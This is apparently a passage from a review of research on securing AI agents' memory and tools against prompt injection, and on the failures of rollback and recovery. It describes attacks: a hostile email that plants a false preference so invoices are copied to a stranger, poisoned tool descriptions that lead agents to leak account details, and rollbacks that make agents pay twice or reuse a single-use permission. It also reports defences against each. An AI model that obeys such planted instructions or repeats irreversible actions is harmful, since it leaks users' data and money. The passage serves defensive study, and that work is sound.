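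Attacks on AgentSys succeeded 0.78% of the time, compared with 30.66% on the unprotected agent. AgentSys completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, about as many as the unprotected agent. Most of the protection came from keeping raw text out of the main context. That alone cut the attack success rate to 2.19%, but the agent then completed only 56.1% of ordinary tasks.

Isolation probably helps so much because an ordinary agent rereads a hostile instruction at every later step. In tasks with four rounds of tool use, attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded 60.5% of the time when they arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third.

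The separation is imperfect because the main agent's software accepts any result it can parse as JSON and doesn't strictly enforce the fields the agent asked for. A text field can also contain whatever the attacker wrote. If the invoice agent asks for a client's name and an amount, the false preference has no obvious place in the answer, but if it asks for "billing instructions", the worker may return the false preference as the requested answer.

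### Poisoned tool descriptions

Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions, the text that tells a model what each tool does, are trustworthy. But outside developers may have written these descriptions, and the agent sees them whenever it plans. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies poisoned descriptions that steer an agent towards a different tool. For example, a backup tool's description could make the agent email a user's account details to an attacker before making a bank transfer, even if the agent never uses the backup tool.

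Shi and colleagues' defence, Tool-Guard, checks each proposed call before it runs. It tests whether the call fits the user's request and the steps so far, and whether the arguments, such as an email address, come from the request or from earlier results. If a call fails either test, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list. The model then plans twice more, each time seeing the tool descriptions from only one list, a process the paper calls isolated planning. The agent can still decide to send an email, but it decides without seeing the backup tool's description.

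In repeated runs on AgentDojo with Tool-Guard, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time with GPT-4o and 0.8% with GPT-4o mini. When an attacker who knew how the defence worked optimised the descriptions to get past it, the rate for GPT-4o mini rose to 2.1%. Without the defence, the same attack succeeded about 15% of the time.

The checks alone blocked attacks as well as the full system did, but the agent then completed only 55.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 72.2% under the full system. Planning with separate lists therefore mainly helps the agent complete its task after a check rejects a call. On ordinary tasks, Tool-Guard used about 45% more tokens than an unprotected agent and took roughly 3.7 times as long.

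Tool-Guard might not stop the invoice email. The outside address appears in an earlier result, so it would pass the check on arguments. To stop the email, the other check would have to detect that the owner never asked for a copy.

### Checking what goes into memory

Developers can also try to stop corruption when the agent proposes to save a memory. Filters that look for hostile commands often miss false claims, so the software also needs a record of where each claim came from. A useful entry for the invoice agent would include the claim, its author, the date and a link to the original message. The software could then apply a simple rule, such as accepting statements about the owner's preferences only from the owner.

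The agent could also ask her before saving anything. She would probably reject a standing instruction to copy her invoices to an unfamiliar address, especially if the request named the stranger who sent the instruction. But Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, and an agent that saves 30 facts a day can't reasonably ask about all of them. It would do better to ask only about entries that affect payments, recipients or permissions, and save the rest with their sources.

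Expiry limits how long a bad entry can do harm. An expected delivery date is little use after the delivery, so the system can delete it automatically. Deleting whatever the agent hasn't used recently is riskier. The invoice agent uses its false note every month, so the note would never expire, while a correct note about a food allergy might disappear because nobody had mentioned food for a year. For lasting preferences, the system could prompt the owner to reconfirm an entry after some months.

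Torres and colleagues also screen entries at retrieval, removing those that seem to contain hidden instructions before the agent reads them. They report that this screen and their policy on saving greatly reduce successful attacks with little loss of usefulness. Filters that judge each entry alone can still admit entries that do harm only later or in combination.

### Memories linked to their evidence

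An agent can check a stored lesson more easily if it can look up the work that produced it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, a memory system that links each short lesson to an explanation of why an earlier attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full record of that attempt. The agent starts a task with all the lessons. It is instructed to open the linked material if a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed attempt, and whenever an action fails.

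Wrong lessons are common enough to justify this. Lee and colleagues studied 355 cases where agents with various memory systems failed tasks they could reliably do without a memory. An AI judge traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed, and in 20% of all cases the item was wrong. In one household task, the agent had learned that the task would be finished as soon as an object was next to a lit lamp. The record of the earlier attempt contradicted this, but the agent couldn't access that record.

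The main test used DeepSeek V4 Flash on household chores, science experiments, crafting in Minecraft, everyday apps and retail customer service. The last column shows how often the agent failed tasks it had solved in most of its original runs without a memory.

| Memory | Average score | Failed tasks it could do before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to evidence | 90.2 | 4.5% |

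The 9.7% comes from rerunning the agent without a memory, so it reflects ordinary variation between runs. Adding linked evidence to the lessons raised the average score by 3.2 points and cost 17% more per task. With another model, GLM-5.3-flash, the gain was 1.8 points on three sets of tasks.

Reading the evidence may not account for all of the improvement. In the household, science and crafting tasks, the agent with WikiTrace did better than the agent with only lessons, even in runs where the WikiTrace agent never opened a record. It reported using fewer lessons in those runs, so the instruction to check them may have made it more selective. AI judges found that opening a record changed the agent's plan in 43% of the runs where it opened one.

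A link lets the agent check a lesson against its source but doesn't prove the lesson is right. If the invoice note linked to its source, the agent could see that a stranger had written the email, but it would also read the hostile text again. If the stranger had successfully forged the owner's address, the source would appear to confirm the note. Lee and colleagues built the agent's memories from its own past work, with no attacker involved, so their results don't show how the system would handle forged evidence.

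WikiTrace also never updates or deletes a lesson, so even if one agent works out that a lesson is wrong, the next agent will start with the same wrong lesson. It puts every lesson in the prompt, which works only while the memory is fairly small.

### Checking before an action

An agent can test a belief against the world just before acting on it. The vending agents only needed to check their inventory before giving the order to restock. A belief about what someone wants is harder to check, because the agent has to ask that person or find something they definitely wrote.

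Checking every belief would take too long, so the agent should check the ones that could do the most damage if wrong. For example, it should confirm a supplier's account number through a source other than the message that supplied it before making a payment, and check the recipients before sending an invoice.

AgentSys sorts tools into those that only read information and those that can change something, and it puts unclear cases in the second group. It then checks the workers' calls to that group. Developers could use the same division to decide when an agent needs a person's approval. The agent could read files freely but would have to ask before sending anything, making a payment or deleting something it can't recover.

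Labels could make approval requests less frequent. Suppose the agent sends 40 emails a day, and in three of them a recipient's address came from an untrusted message. The owner would need to review only those three, and each request could show her where the address came from. She is more likely to read three requests carefully than 40. Approval still fails if she believes the same falsehood as the agent, as she might if a forged invoice looks like one from her regular supplier.

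Yu and colleagues reduce the overhead of checking in another way, by running a detailed check only when the agent detects a risk. This added 8.3% to the agent's response time. However, an agent that has already accepted a false note may not detect any risk when it acts on the note.

### Deleting an error and its copies

The owner will probably delete the false invoice note when she discovers it, but by then the agent may have repeated the preference in a session record, a summary and a procedure for sending invoices. The current conversation may also contain the error, so she may have to repair both the conversation and the memory, as Xiao and colleagues did.

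To find the copies, the system has to record what the agent had read when it wrote each entry. An investigator can then trace forward from the hostile email to every entry that might depend on it. This search will turn up many harmless entries, for the same reason that untrusted labels spread. If the agent reads ten memories before writing a new one, the new entry may depend on any of them, so after enough sessions a large part of the memory will be suspect. A person or another model then has to separate the entries that repeat the false preference from those the agent only wrote after reading it.

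Deletion also leaves nothing to contradict the email if the agent reads it again. A safer fix is to replace the note with a correction, for example that the owner does not want invoices copied to that address and that an earlier note was wrong. The software should protect the correction from compaction, since a summary might omit it.

### Restoring an earlier state

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of part of the agent's state. Rollback restores a checkpoint after a failure. The result depends on when the system saved the checkpoint and what the checkpoint includes, though rollback seems simpler than finding every false entry.

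A checkpoint saved after an error entered will contain the error. The research agent chose Coca-Cola on turn 5, so restoring its state from turn 20 would bring back the wrong company and the plan based on it. It would also erase the later failed searches, which were evidence against that plan. Restoring turn 4 would remove the mistake, but the agent would face the same question and might give the same answer. The invoice agent might also reread the email and save the same false preference. Whoever restores the agent therefore also has to remove the corrupted input or add a correction.

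Most checkpoints cover only part of what the agent depends on. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems and found three main types of checkpoint. Some save the agent's conversation and progress, others its project files, and the broadest save the whole computing environment, including running programs. None of them includes the outside world. Cline, a coding agent, lets its user restore the files, the task history or both.

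Restoring only part of a system can create a combination of states that never existed. Suppose a coding agent removes malware from a project, scans the clean files and records that they passed. A rollback then restores the files from before the cleanup but keeps the agent's record of the scan. The agent releases the malware because it relies on a genuine scan result for a different version of the project.

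Wu and colleagues list five ways in which a rollback can go wrong:

1. The checkpoint omits part of the agent's internal state.
2. It combines parts of the state from different times.
3. The outside world has changed since the system made the checkpoint.
4. The agent makes different choices when it repeats its work.
5. The checkpoint has no record of something the agent has already done outside.

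Wu and colleagues demonstrated three attacks that exploit these problems, making Hermes accept malware as verified, Cline forward mail without permission and LangGraph pay twice. An attacker can exploit these faults without tampering with a checkpoint. The researchers also tested five systems in 1,735 runs and found that recovery failures were common, though the kind of failure depended on what each system restored.

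### Effects that rollback can't undo

Rolling an agent back to an earlier state doesn't undo the emails or payments it has already sent, and it can make the agent forget that it sent them. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then contacts a service to confirm the receipt. Bob controls that service and makes it return a response that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays Bob another $500.

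To guard against repeated requests, banks and other services often identify each one by a unique reference and ignore any later request with the same reference. This works for ordinary programs, which can send exactly the same request again. But a language model may generate a new reference after the rollback, so the bank treats the repeated payment as a new one.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running on the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a rollback and in none of the 10 trials without one. The researchers placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the trials show the effect of a badly timed rollback but don't measure how often one occurs. They also collected reports of related problems, such as repeated tool calls and emails, from users and developers of 12 agent frameworks.

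Rollback can also restore a used permission. In another of their examples, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and gives the agent a single-use code. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rolls the agent back to just after it received the code, then tells it to delete a different customer's data. In both tests where the server checked only that the code was genuine, the second deletion succeeded. When the server also kept a list of used codes, it rejected every attempt.

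Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, ACRFence, which keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the state that the rollback restores. When the restored agent tries to act, a language model compares the new request with the log. If the agent is repeating a payment, ACRFence returns the earlier result without paying again. If the recipient or the amount has changed, it blocks the request until somebody explicitly approves a new course of action. It also warns the agent about permissions it has already used. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested ACRFence, and the model that compares the requests could make mistakes or be manipulated by an attacker.

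Few studies of agent memory address recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 27 included any way to roll back an agent's state. It argues that developers should treat a rollback as risky in itself, because rolling back can repeat payments and restore revoked permissions.

The copied invoices need a different kind of repair. The owner can ask the recipient to delete them, tell the client what happened and change any bank details the invoices revealed, but she needs a list of every copy the agent sent. Rolling the agent back to before the first copy would leave it with no record of them, so the list has to come from her mail server or from a log that the rollback doesn't change.
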